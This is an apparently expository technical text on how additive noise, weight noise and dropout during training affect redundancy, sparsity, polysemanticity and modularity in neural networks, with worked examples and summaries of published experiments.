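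Two equally precise codes can differ in how well they withstand added noise. Suppose both have a precision of 1. In the first, the noise along the signal's direction has variance 1 and is unrelated to the noise in other directions. Adding fresh noise of variance 1 to every neuron halves the precision, to 0.5. In the second, the noise has variance 100 along one axis and 0.1 along another, and most of the signal lies along the noisy axis. Nearly all the precision comes from the small part of the signal on the quiet axis. The same fresh noise raises the variance there from 0.1 to 1.1, so the precision drops to 0.1. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that redundancy is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness, because some redundant codes are very fragile and some synergistic ones are as robust as a code can be.

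## Training with additive noise

Engineers often add random noise to an artificial network during training, usually to keep it from memorising the training examples. They draw new noise at every step and normally switch it off once training ends. Training can change how strongly each unit carries a signal, so a network may tolerate the noise without storing anything twice. Whether it can depends on where the noise enters and what limits the strength of the units' signals.

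### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what small input noise does on average. Take a network with one input x, output y(x) and target t, and suppose that training minimises ½(y − t)². The noise ξ has mean 0 and variance η². If it is small, it changes the output to roughly y + ξy′ + ½ξ²y″, where y′ is the slope of the output with respect to the input and y″ is its curvature. Putting this into the error and averaging over the noise gives

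½(y − t)² + ½η²[(y′)² + (y − t)y″]

The first part is the ordinary error. The curvature term can be negative, which makes the formula unsafe to minimise directly, but Bishop showed that this term becomes negligible near the best solution, because the output there is close to the average target for each input and y − t averages to almost zero. The remaining penalty is ½η²(y′)². With many inputs and outputs, it is ½η² times the sum of the squared slopes of every output with respect to every input.

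For example, let y = wx, where x has variance 1 and the target is x. Without noise, the best weight is w = 1. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to x lowers the best weight to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, because a smaller weight passes on less noise, though it also underestimates the signal.

The penalty also affects how a network uses redundant inputs. Suppose two inputs carry the same signal with independent noise. A network that uses only one of them has weights of 1 and 0, whose squares add up to 1. If it uses both, with weights of ½, the squares add up to ½. Input noise therefore favours using every copy of the signal already in the input. This doesn't imply that a network will make new copies in its hidden layers.

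Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the analysis to noise in every layer except the last. For squared error, the main part of the penalty is

R = ½ Σₖ σₖ²‖Jₖ‖²

averaged over the inputs. Here σₖ² is the variance of the noise in layer k, and ‖Jₖ‖² is the sum of the squared slopes of the outputs with respect to that layer's activations. The full effect of the noise includes further terms, but R was larger than these in tests on networks with six layers, both before training and in its first 100 steps. On a set of photographed house numbers, networks that trained on R in place of noise had nearly the same test error throughout training as networks that trained with noise.

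The penalty is heaviest near the output, because noise from every earlier layer passes through the later ones. Camuto and colleagues found that the weights became smaller from layer to layer in networks trained with noise, but showed no such ordering in networks trained without it. They interpret this as a preference for smoother functions in the later layers. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern could be that large early weights make the hidden activations large compared with the noise.

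### One strong unit or several weak ones

Suppose several hidden units carry the same signal S. Unit i outputs gᵢS plus independent noise of variance s², where gᵢ is its gain. The next layer adds up the outputs with weights vᵢ, and Σvᵢgᵢ must equal 1 if the result is to be S plus noise. The noise in the result has variance s²Σvᵢ². It is smallest when each weight is proportional to the unit's gain, which leaves

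s²/Σgᵢ²

Only the sum of the squared gains matters, so one unit with gain 2 is as good as four units with gain 1. The table compares three ways of arranging four units, with s² = 1. In the third column, the readout adjusts to the units that remain.

| Gains | Noise variance | Noise variance without unit 1 | Sum of absolute gains | Sum of squared gains | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
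| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | signal gone | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.41, 1.41, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Training with additive noise does not favor any one of the arrangements, because they all perform equally well when every unit is present. They differ greatly in how well they perform after a unit is lost.

The gain can also exceed 2. A single unit with gain 4 reduces the noise variance to 0.06, which is lower than four units with gain 1 can achieve. ReLU units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of them can amplify a unit's signal without changing the noiseless output. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does this, and it divides that unit's part of the penalty R by 100.

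In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) injected noise into a three-layer network only before the second or third layer. The weights, biases and activations before the injection point grew very large, which made the noise comparatively small.

### Limits that make copies worthwhile

A network can't overcome the noise this way if something caps each unit's range. The output of a tanh unit, for example, always lies between −1 and 1. If S is either −1 or 1 and the noise has variance 1, a decoder that reads the sign of one such unit is wrong at least 15.9% of the time. With four copies, the error rate can fall to 2.3%. A single unit that could reach −2 and 2 would do just as well. Even with a cap, copies are only worth having below the threshold that the previous section gave for two noisy neurons.

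Whether a penalty on large activations favours copies depends on its form. The three arrangements in the table have the same sum of squares, so a penalty on squared activations limits amplification without favouring one unit or several. A penalty on absolute values (an L1 penalty) favours a single unit, while a penalty that grows faster than the square favours copies, as the fourth powers show. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights, is neutral in this example because the sums of the squared incoming and outgoing weights both depend only on Σgᵢ².

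Normalisation methods also differ in whether they limit each unit or only the layer's total power. Batch normalisation rescales each unit to a fixed variance across inputs, so if noise is added straight afterwards, copying a signal across several units helps. Layer normalisation, common in language models, rescales all the units of a layer together. This limits their total power, but one unit can still take a much larger share than the others.

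### Noise in the weights

If the outgoing weights have random errors of fixed size, large activations are a disadvantage because they multiply those errors. For a signal of variance 1 and weight errors of variance r², the errors add noise of variance about r²Σgᵢ² to the readout, where gᵢ is the gain of unit i. If the activations also have noise, with variance s², the best total gain is moderate, with Σgᵢ² = s/r. Weight errors therefore limit how much amplification is useful, but the best total is the same whether one unit supplies it or several do.

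Errors proportional to each weight favour spreading the output over several units. Let cᵢ = vᵢgᵢ be the share of the output that comes from unit i, so that the shares add up to 1. If each weight is off by an independent random fraction with variance r², the output noise has variance r²Σcᵢ². This is r² when one unit produces the whole output and r²/4 when four units contribute equally. Enlarging the activations doesn't reduce this noise, because the outgoing weights shrink to match and the shares stay the same. Dropout noise, which grows with the activation, favours spreading for a similar reason.

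Alan Murray and Peter Edwards (1994), in *Enhanced MLP Performance and Fault Tolerance Resulting from Synaptic Weight Noise During Training*, applied an expansion like Bishop's to noisy weights. They predicted that this noise would make networks more fault-tolerant, and simulations on two classification problems supported the prediction. The calculation with shares suggests one way this can happen. When four units contribute equally, a broken connection removes a quarter of the signal instead of all of it.

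### Sparse codes from noisy inputs

Noise in the input is harder to counteract, because a larger incoming weight amplifies the noise along with the signal. Extra copies don't help either, because they all receive the same noise.

In their main experiments, Bricken and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons to reconstruct clean CIFAR10 images from versions with added Gaussian noise. They represented each image either by its 3,072 raw pixel values or by a 256-number summary from another trained network. The more noise they added, the fewer neurons were active for any given input.

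The explanation lies in the threshold of the ReLU. A neuron whose total input is far below zero stays silent whatever the noise does, while an active neuron passes the noise on. For Gaussian noise, the amount that gets through depends on how far the noiseless input is from zero, measured in standard deviations of the noise:

| Noiseless input to the ReLU | Mean squared error in the output, as a share of the noise variance |
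|---|---|
| −2 | 0.6% |
| −1 | 7.5% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 96% |

A neuron should therefore stay well below zero unless the input contains something it can help reconstruct. When it turns on, it should go well above zero, so that the noise rarely switches it off. Bricken and colleagues derived a third effect by considering pairs of neurons that are active together. If their incoming weights are similar, their errors are correlated and can add up in the reconstruction. Neurons with different incoming weights avoid this, so noise encourages each neuron to specialise.

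The trained networks largely matched these predictions. The neurons' biases, the constants added to their inputs, became negative and settled near a common value. Forcing all neurons to share a single bias made almost no difference to performance or sparsity. When the networks were trained on raw images with noise of about σ = 0.3 or more, many neurons began to respond to edges at particular positions and angles or to small spots, much like cells in the visual system. The networks also stayed sparse after Bricken and colleagues gradually removed the noise. In a version that classified images, training with σ = 0.3 reduced the share of active neurons from 66% to 45%, while accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%.

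Bishop's sensitivity penalty alone does not explain these codes. Bricken and colleagues report that training with this penalty instead of noise produced neither the sparsity nor the edge detectors. Bishop's expansion assumes small noise and a smooth network, but a ReLU has a sharp bend at the point where noise can switch a neuron on or off. Tanh and sigmoid units did not become sparse. They can block noise at either end of their range, so training with noise does not favor the off state.

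The effect also depends on how the network is trained. With plain gradient descent on the 256-number summaries, a low learning rate and large batches could leave about half the neurons active and the biases unchanged. In deeper networks that classified images, some of the apparent sparsity came from dead neurons, which never respond to any input. A layer with many dead neurons behaves like a smaller, densely active layer. A different optimiser solved this problem in a three-layer network. But in AlexNet, a convolutional image network, accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62% and did not recover when the noise stopped.

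Bricken and colleagues also trained a small three-block GPT-2 language model, adding noise before the feed-forward layer in each block. With σ = 3, the share of active neurons fell from 17% to 6% in the first block, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third. There were no dead neurons, and performance after the noise stopped was not significantly worse. Because the noise was added inside the network, the model might have reduced its effect by amplifying the signal, though GPT-2's layer normalisation may have limited this. The model is tiny compared with current language models, so the percentages may not carry over.

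Sparsity alone is weak evidence of low redundancy, because two neurons that respond only to the same rare feature are both sparse and redundant. The stronger evidence is the third effect, the pressure on neurons to differ, and the low covariance that Bricken and colleagues observed between neurons' activations. Low covariance does not rule out other forms of redundancy, such as the kind in the parity code.

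### Polysemantic neurons when there is room for all

Lecomte and colleagues argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that a network can end up with polysemantic neurons by accident even if it concentrates each feature in one neuron. An earlier report of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes a toy network with n features and m hidden neurons, where m is at least n. Each training input contains exactly one feature. The network uses the same weights to encode the feature in the hidden layer and to decode it, with a ReLU on the output and an L1 penalty on the hidden activations.

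The weights start out random, and each feature involves many neurons. The benefit of reconstructing a feature pushes each of its weights up in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty pushes them all down by the same amount. Weights above a threshold therefore grow, and those below it shrink. The threshold rises as weights disappear, until only one neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

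Two features may start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them no longer has its largest weight there after training. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU can keep the features separate, as in the earlier example of two features in one unit, so training does not push them onto different neurons.

There are about n²/2 pairs of features. Each pair starts on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and half of these pairs have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

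n²/(4m)

For 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range of widths agreed well with the formula. Widening the layer is therefore an inefficient way to prevent accidental sharing, which becomes rare only when the number of neurons approaches n², or 65,536 in this case.

In this toy network, the L1 penalty concentrates each feature in one neuron. Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity. However, Gaussian noise of equal size in every hidden neuron could not do so by itself in this network. Such noise has the same distribution in every direction, so rotating all the features together changes neither the signal nor the distribution of errors at the output. Something else has to single out individual neurons, such as a penalty, a nonlinear function in the hidden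 layer or noise with a different distribution.

The result also depends on features never appearing together, since two features with opposite signs would cancel out. A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features often appeared together. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely do, although measuring the effect would be useful.

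Spare neurons do not become backups in this model. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, at least 3,840 neurons end up with no feature, yet removing a single polysemantic neuron destroys two features. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a different hypothesis about how noise leads to polysemanticity, which it attributes to Marshall and Kirchner. They propose that noise such as dropout makes representations redundant, and that this redundancy makes neurons polysemantic.

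Noise might make neurons less polysemantic. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that starting a model with negative biases made its neurons about as monosemantic as those in the best model with an L1 penalty, and gave a lower error on the task. Training with noisy inputs drives biases negative, and Bricken and colleagues suggest that it could help to remove polysemanticity. This evidence is indirect, since biases that start negative may affect training differently from biases that become negative later.

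It remains unclear how much of the polysemanticity in language models is accidental, and some of it may come from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron can look polysemantic because it detects a word that has several meanings. Correcting for this in GPT-2 reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in layer 6 and 10.4% on average across layers. These figures are conservative because the correction covered only the 50 neurons that responded most clearly to each word's form.

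## Why dropout spreads a signal over many units

A network can overcome additive noise by making one unit's signal stronger. This does not work against dropout, because dropout noise grows with the signal. The network can instead divide the signal among several units, so that each dropped unit removes only a small part of it.

### The noise in a readout

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to control overfitting, in which a network fits chance patterns in its training data. At each training step, dropout sets each unit to zero with probability p, independently of the others, and multiplies the surviving units by 1/(1 − p). This rescaling keeps each unit's average output the same, so the network can use all its units after training without adjustment.

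If a unit's activation is a, its average after dropout is (1 − p) · a/(1 − p) = a. The average of its square is (1 − p) · a²/(1 − p)², or a²/(1 − p). Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance:

a²/(1 − p) − a² = p/(1 − p) · a²

Suppose the next layer adds up the activations with weights wᵢ, so that unit i contributes wᵢaᵢ. Because units drop out independently, their variances add:

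variance of the readout = p/(1 − p) · Σ(wᵢaᵢ)²

The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 10%, 1 at 50% and 4 at 80%.

If a single unit makes a contribution of x, the variance is p/(1 − p) · x². If n units contribute x/n each, the sum contains n terms of x²/n², and the variance falls to

p/(1 − p) · x²/n

With p = 0.5, one unit gives a variance of x² and four units give x²/4.

Amplifying a unit's activation and shrinking its outgoing weight by the same factor leaves this variance unchanged, because the product wᵢaᵢ stays the same.

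A network can also reduce dropout noise by transmitting less of the signal. Suppose the target is x and n units together contribute c. The average squared error is (x − c)² + p/(1 − p) · c²/n. At p = 0.5, a single unit minimizes this error by transmitting half of x, which leaves 0.5x². Four units minimize it by transmitting 0.8x, which leaves 0.2x². Spreading the signal therefore reduces the noise and lets more of the signal through.

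Dropout heavily penalizes contributions that cancel. Two units that contribute 3 and −2 produce the same sum as two that contribute 0.5 each, but the squares of their contributions add up to 13 instead of 0.5.

### A penalty that depends on use

In *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) applied dropout to the inputs of simple models such as logistic regression, which predicts the probability q of a yes-or-no outcome. Averaging over the noise turns dropout into a penalty on the weights. For the weight βⱼ of input xⱼ, the penalty on each training example is approximately

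½ · p/(1 − p) · q(1 − q) · xⱼ²βⱼ²

The last part is the squared contribution from the readout formula. With additive noise of variance σ², the corresponding penalty is ½σ² · q(1 − q) · βⱼ². This does not contain xⱼ, so it penalizes a weight even on examples where its input is zero.

Dropout therefore penalizes weights on rare features less. If an input equals 1 in 4% of examples and 0 in the rest, a weight of 5 on it incurs the same average penalty as a weight of 1 on an input that is always 1, provided the predictions are equally uncertain. The factor q(1 − q) lowers the penalty further when several features appear together and produce a confident prediction. For very confident predictions, however, the approximation tends to underestimate the true penalty.

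Wager and colleagues simulated a task with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. After training on 75 examples, logistic regression with dropout correctly classified 73% of the test examples that had an active useful feature, compared with 66% for logistic regression with an ordinary penalty on squared weights. The difference was small over all test examples, 55% against 53%, because most contained no useful signal.

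The same dependence on use affects how many copies a feature should have. Suppose a layer of r units gives feature k its own group of nₖ units, and let sₖ be the root-mean-square size of the feature's contribution over all inputs. The dropout variance is then p/(1 − p) · Σsₖ²/nₖ. For a fixed number of units, it is smallest when nₖ is proportional to sₖ, which gives

p/(1 − p) · (Σsₖ)²/r

A feature that appears 4% as often as another, but contributes as much when it does appear, has an sₖ one fifth as large, so it should get one fifth as many units.

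### Equal contributions in linear networks

A network need not give each feature its own units. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, worked out the best arrangement for a linear network with one hidden layer, squared error and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. Hidden unit i reads the input along a direction vᵢ and writes to the output along a direction uᵢ. With λ = p/(1 − p), dropout adds an average penalty of

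λ Σ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖²

where ‖uᵢ‖ and ‖vᵢ‖ are the lengths of the two lists of weights. Mianjy and colleagues proved that the product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ is the same for every hidden unit at the best solution.

The proof is easiest to follow for an autoencoder (a network that reproduces its input) that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. Rotating its hidden layer redistributes the weights among the units without changing the output. If one unit has larger weights than another, some rotation makes the two more equal and lowers the dropout penalty. At every local minimum, therefore, all units have weights of equal size, however low the dropout rate. Adding Gaussian noise of equal size to every unit does not equalize the weights in this way.

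In simulations with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, the differences between units shrank towards zero during training, and shrank faster at higher dropout rates.

A linear network picks out perpendicular directions in the input and passes each one on with a certain strength. If these directions are the features and sₖ are their strengths, the lowest possible penalty is (λ/r)(Σsₖ)², the same expression as before. It penalises the total strength of all the features, so the best network reduces every strength by the same amount and drops any feature that would fall below zero. If ρ features survive, the reduction is

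λ · (sum of their target strengths)/(r + λρ)

Suppose the target strengths for transmitting two features are 4 and 2. The table lists the strengths the network should actually use.

| Dropout rate | 2 hidden units | 4 hidden units | 8 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.40 and 1.40 | 3.67 and 1.67 | 3.82 and 1.82 |
| 50% | 2.50 and 0.50 | 3.00 and 1.00 | 3.40 and 1.40 |
| 80% | 1.33 and 0 | 2.00 and 0 | 2.50 and 0.50 |

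At a dropout rate of 80%, a layer of two or four units should use every unit for the stronger feature. Below a certain rate, the weaker feature is worth including too. With two units, the best arrangement is then the same pair of mixtures as in the earlier example of two noisy neurons.

### When dropout limits the number of features

The strengths in the table depend only on λ/r, so doubling the number of hidden units has the same effect as halving λ. Cavazza, Lane and colleagues (2017) explain why in *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization*. Duplicating every hidden unit and dividing all the weights by √2 leaves the network's function unchanged. Each unit's squared contribution falls to a quarter, but there are twice as many units, so the penalty halves. If the layer can grow without limit, the penalty can get as close to zero as desired without losing any feature.

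A low-rank bias is a tendency to transmit few independent features. For dropout's low-rank bias to stay equally strong as units are added, λ has to grow in proportion to the number of units. A dropout rate of 50% for one unit would have to rise to 91% for 10 units and 99% for 100. Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2017) tested this in a companion paper, *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*, using a 100-by-100 matrix made from ten underlying components plus noise. Dropout at a fixed rate of 10% had little effect on the number of components in the solution. When the rate rose with the number of units, the method recovered the correct number.

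The same penalty thus produces both equal contributions and a low-rank bias. If a layer is narrow for its dropout rate, the network stores fewer features and spreads each more evenly across units. If the layer is very wide, the network can keep nearly all its features, and the extra units mainly help spread them.

Equal contributions don't guarantee that every feature has a backup. In the case with four hidden units, a 50% dropout rate and best strengths of 3 and 1, three units can hold the stronger feature and one the weaker, with all four contributing equally. Alternatively, all four units can hold mixtures in which the stronger feature has √3 times the weight of the weaker, with two units adding the weaker feature and two subtracting it. Both arrangements compute the same function and have a dropout penalty of 4.

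In both arrangements, removing any one unit changes the output by an average squared amount of 1. But if the units hold separate features, losing the fourth unit destroys all information about the weaker feature. If they hold mixtures, a new readout could recover both features from any three units. The penalty does not distinguish between these cases because it measures the disturbance to the existing readout, not the information that remains.

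### Units that learn the same function

Nonlinear units cannot be rotated freely, because that would change what they compute. Dropout can still push them towards computing the same thing as each other. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, analysed dropout in the last hidden layer of a network with squared error. In this setting, dropout increases the average loss by half of the readout variance derived above.

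Suppose a network with two ReLU units should output 1 for each of two training inputs. Each unit could handle one input, with contributions of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squares of these contributions, which dropout penalises, add up to 2. If both units contribute (½, ½), the output is the same but the squares add up to 1. More generally, if part of one unit's contribution is not proportional to the target across the inputs, another unit needs an opposite part to cancel it, and dropout penalises both parts.

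Dropout penalises specialisation in this example, whereas Bricken and colleagues found that noisy inputs encourage ReLU neurons to specialise.

Zhang and Xu call it condensation when the incoming weights of many units align along a few directions. They fitted a curve with a network of 1,000 tanh units, initialized so that the weights stayed close to their starting values when trained without dropout. When they added dropout, the weights gathered around a few directions. Units whose incoming weights and biases point the same way respond to the same property of the input, so a condensed network can behave like a much narrower one.

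To check the cause, they took a network that had been trained without dropout until it fitted the data, then continued training it either with dropout or with the calculated penalty and no random deletions. Both led to condensation, but the ordinary randomness of training on two examples at a time did not. Dropout also reduced the number of distinct weight directions in ResNet-18, a larger image network, though the theory covers only the last hidden layer.

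Condensation requires some variety in the data. Zhang and Xu observed no condensation when they trained on a single example. With only one input, units can make equal contributions even if their incoming weights point in different directions. Their proof for ReLU networks covers only inputs that consist of a single number.

*Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) identifies a more general gap in the theory. Earlier analyses average over the random deletions, but training uses one set of deletions at a time. The averaged penalty can still approximate dropout's effect well. When Zhang and Xu trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits at a low learning rate, dropout and the explicit penalty gave similar test accuracy, both above 88%, compared with 79% without either.

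### How much information gets through many layers

The variance formula concerns a readout that always uses the same weights. Marshall and Kirchner ask instead how much information could get through if the network used the best possible code. Suppose a layer can carry C bits without dropout, and let D be the dropout rate. If the code has no redundancy, each dropout layer destroys a fraction D of the information that reaches it. After L layers, the remaining capacity is

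C(1 − D)ᴸ

If each layer corrects the errors of the previous layer, the capacity is C(1 − D) however many layers there are. With D = 0.1 and L = 10, the capacity is 0.35C without error correction and 0.9C with it.

The proof covers a single dropout layer. It assumes independent units with high precision and reserves the value zero for dropped units, so that the next layer can detect which ones are missing. ReLU units often output zero even when they haven't been dropped, which makes a dropped unit harder to recognise. This matters most at low precision. With a dropout rate of 10%, a unit that can only be −1 or 1 has a capacity of 0.9 bits, because a zero always means the unit was dropped. The capacity is only 0.76 bits if the two values are 0 and 1.

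Adding layers to a neural network is similar to adding links to a chain of communication stations, where each link randomly erases symbols. Pakzad, Fragouli and Shokrollahi analyze such chains in *Coding Schemes for Line Networks*. If the stations only forward what they receive, losses accumulate with each link. If each station decodes the message and re-encodes it, the chain can reach the capacity of its worst link. For identical links, these two cases correspond to Marshall and Kirchner's two formulas.

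The stations can reach that capacity only by coding over long blocks of symbols. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Capacity Scalability of Line Networks with Batched Codes*, proved that if the block length is fixed and every link can cause errors, the achievable rate must eventually fall exponentially with the number of links, even if every station recodes. The rate can stay constant if the block length grows with the logarithm of the number of links. A neural network normally processes each input separately, so the width of a layer limits the block length.

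This limit is mild for ordinary networks. *Upper Bound Scalability on Achievable Rates of Batched Codes for Line Networks* (2020) models an erasure as multiplication by a random 0 or 1, which is dropout without the rescaling. Its upper bound contains the factor (1 − Dᴺ)ᴸ for blocks of N symbols. With a dropout rate of D = 0.1 and L = 10 layers, this factor is 0.35 for one unit, 0.90 for two and practically 1 for ten.

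That bound covers only cases where the whole block disappears. In wide layers, a more common problem is that the number of dropped units varies. In a layer of 100 units with a 10% dropout rate, more than ten units drop out 42% of the time, and a code that uses the full 0.9C can't tolerate those extra losses. A code designed to tolerate 20 missing units can carry 0.8C and get through ten layers more than 99% of the time. Wider layers can come closer to 0.9C because the share of dropped units varies less.

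Plain copies are much less efficient. Storing everything twice reduces the capacity to 0.5C, and even if every layer restores any missing copy, a given item has about a 10% chance of losing both copies in the same layer within ten layers. Better codes store combinations, as in the earlier example where three units hold two bits and their parity. Those three units protect both bits against one deletion, while copying would need four.

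A linear readout cannot use the parity unit to recover a missing bit, because it applies the same weights whichever unit is missing. The variance argument therefore supports units that make similar contributions, while the capacity argument supports error-correcting codes that may contain no duplicate units.

The capacity formulas also do not guarantee that training will find a good code, or that one layer can decode it. Marshall and Kirchner used dropout while training a very deep network to preserve part of its input, and estimated how much information about the input reached each layer. The amount did not decay exponentially with depth, so a network can learn some error correction when the task is designed to require it.

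The argument has less force in practical networks for two reasons. First, in transformers, the networks behind most language models, each block adds its result to a running total. Dropout usually deletes parts of what a block adds, so information already in the total can bypass later deletions. Second, many tasks need far less than the full capacity. An image classifier with ten classes needs to deliver only 3.3 bits, which leaves plenty of room for redundancy.

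### Why the pattern of deletion matters

Storing a feature in several units helps protect it against dropout because units drop out independently. Suppose one feature has variance 4, another has variance 1, and a layer has two units. The layer can store one feature in each unit or the stronger feature in both. The table gives the average squared error when the decoder receives a list of the dropped units and outputs the mean for any feature it cannot recover.

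| Deletion pattern | One feature in each unit | Stronger feature in both units |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit drops out independently half the time | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Both units drop out together half the time | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Only unit 2 drops out, half the time | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Each unit is missing half the time in the first two rows, but copying a feature into both units helps only in the first. In the second row, both units always disappear together, so the second copy adds nothing. In the third row, unit 1 is always available, so a copy in unit 2 never helps. Order also matters there, since swapping the two features in the best arrangement would raise the error from 0.5 to 2.0.

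Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, extended the pattern in the third row to a whole layer. Nested dropout numbers the units from 1 to K. For each training example, it draws a random cut-off b, keeps units 1 to b and sets the rest to zero, so a unit is present only when all the units before it are present. Rippel and colleagues drew b from a geometric distribution, in which unit j survives with probability ρʲ⁻¹ for some ρ below 1.

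A later unit that repeats an earlier one therefore adds no information. It is most useful when it holds whatever most reduces the error left by the earlier units. Rippel and colleagues proved that an autoencoder has exactly one best solution if its decoder is linear and the decoder's directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The first unit holds the direction in which the data vary most, the second holds the next most variable direction, and so on. This is principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data.

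An ordinary autoencoder of this kind can mix the same directions across its units in countless ways without affecting the error, as long as the decoder undoes the mixing. Nested dropout removes most of this freedom without making the complete code less accurate, because every best solution under nested dropout is also a best solution for the ordinary autoencoder. Independent dropout, by contrast, makes the network transmit its features more weakly.

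The last units rarely take part in training. With ρ = 0.9 and 100 units, the cut-off falls beyond unit 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Rippel and colleagues addressed this by freezing each unit once it stopped changing and focusing training on the later ones.

The result is a code that users can shorten. Rippel and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 code units on small colour images and reconstructed the images from the first 16, 64, 128, 256 or all 1,024 bits. Reconstruction quality improved steadily with code length. Such a code tolerates the loss of its last units, but training never removes the first unit, so it doesn't encourage the network to duplicate that unit's information elsewhere.

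## What dropout does to trained networks

In theory, dropout should make units contribute more evenly, and a layer that is narrow for its dropout rate should hold fewer features. Researchers have tested both predictions, but mostly in separate experiments with different networks and measures. Many of the results fit the theory, although some of these have other possible explanations, and a few results don't fit at all.

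### Near-copies in small networks

Proca and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units on two simple tasks. Each input is a pair of bits. In the COPY task, the network outputs the first bit. In the XOR task, it outputs 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. They used dropout rates of 0%, 10%, 30% and 50%, with ten networks for each setting. They then estimated what share of the information that pairs of units carry about the next layer is redundant. The redundant share rose significantly with dropout on both tasks.

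Because this measure is a share of the total, it can rise when a network loses unique or synergistic information, even if no new copies appear. This makes the ablations an important check. When Proca and colleagues set units to zero one by one, COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their units were gone. XOR networks were still fragile. Their accuracy fell quickly when the most synergistic units were removed first, and much more slowly when the least synergistic were.

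One reason for the difference may be that XOR has two parts to copy, so dropout can make only half as many copies of each. Suppose the next layer adds up the units' contributions and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0.5. In a COPY network, all ten units of a layer can hold the first bit and contribute 0.1 each, so the output stays correct after the loss of any five. No single ReLU unit in the first hidden layer can compute XOR, but two kinds of unit can compute it together, one responding only to the input (1, 0) and the other only to (0, 1). With five units of each kind, each active unit contributes 0.2, and losing three of the same kind makes the network fail on one of the four inputs.

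In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) looked for copies in larger networks by sorting units into clusters. They trained 270 networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Some had dropout, at one of 14 rates from 5% to 70%, and others had one of two penalties on the weights. For each layer, they measured the similarity between every pair of units and chose the clusters that maximised a modularity score, Q. Q is the share of all similarity that falls within clusters, minus the share expected by chance.

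Dropout raised Q far more than either penalty did, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would lower Q by spreading each function over many units. The number of clusters hardly changed and was rarely more than six. They concluded that the units within each cluster had become near-copies of each other.

Q can rise without units becoming near-copies, because it depends on the ratio of similarity within groups to similarity between them. Suppose four units form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.5 within each pair and 0.1 between units from different pairs, which gives a Q of 0.21. Q rises to 0.32 if the similarity within pairs increases to 0.9, making the units in each pair near-copies. It rises by the same amount if the similarity within pairs stays at 0.5 and the similarity between pairs falls to 0.056. Near-copies are still the more likely explanation, since Zhang and Xu observed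 directly that dropout makes the incoming weights of many units line up.

Lange and colleagues found the clearest increase in Q when they compared units by how they respond to inputs. They also compared units by how they affect the output, which produced largely different clusters. Two units can therefore respond to the same images but affect the network's answer differently. Such units hold redundant information, but one may be unable to replace the other unless the later layers adapt.

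### Groups in the weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) grouped units by the weights that connect them, without using activations. A network is clusterable if its units divide into groups with strong connections within groups and weak connections between them. In fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, dropout made the weights more clusterable. The networks trained with dropout were also more clusterable than copies with each layer's weights randomly shuffled, so the effect does not come only from having a few large weights and many small ones.

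An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), gives figures for ten networks per setting. Pruning removed 90% of each network's weights, and an algorithm then divided the network into four groups. The table shows the share of a group's total connection weight that leads outside the group, averaged over the four groups and converted from the paper's clusterability score. A lower share means a more clusterable network.

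| Images | Dropout rate | Share leading outside, no dropout | Share leading outside, dropout | Test accuracy, no dropout | Test accuracy, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50% | 50% | 46% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Clothing | 50% | 47% | 43% | 89.3% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10, in grey | 20% | 52% | 46% | 41.5% | 42.2% |

The differences are consistent but modest. Even with dropout, more than 40% of the connection weight leads outside the group. In untrained networks, the share is roughly 57% to 61%.

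Dropout also has little effect unless the networks learn something. When the networks were trained on random images with random labels, which they could not learn, dropout lowered the share by only one percentage point. Filan and colleagues found that VGG networks, a larger type of image network, were typically more clusterable than their shuffled versions only if training combined dropout with pruning.

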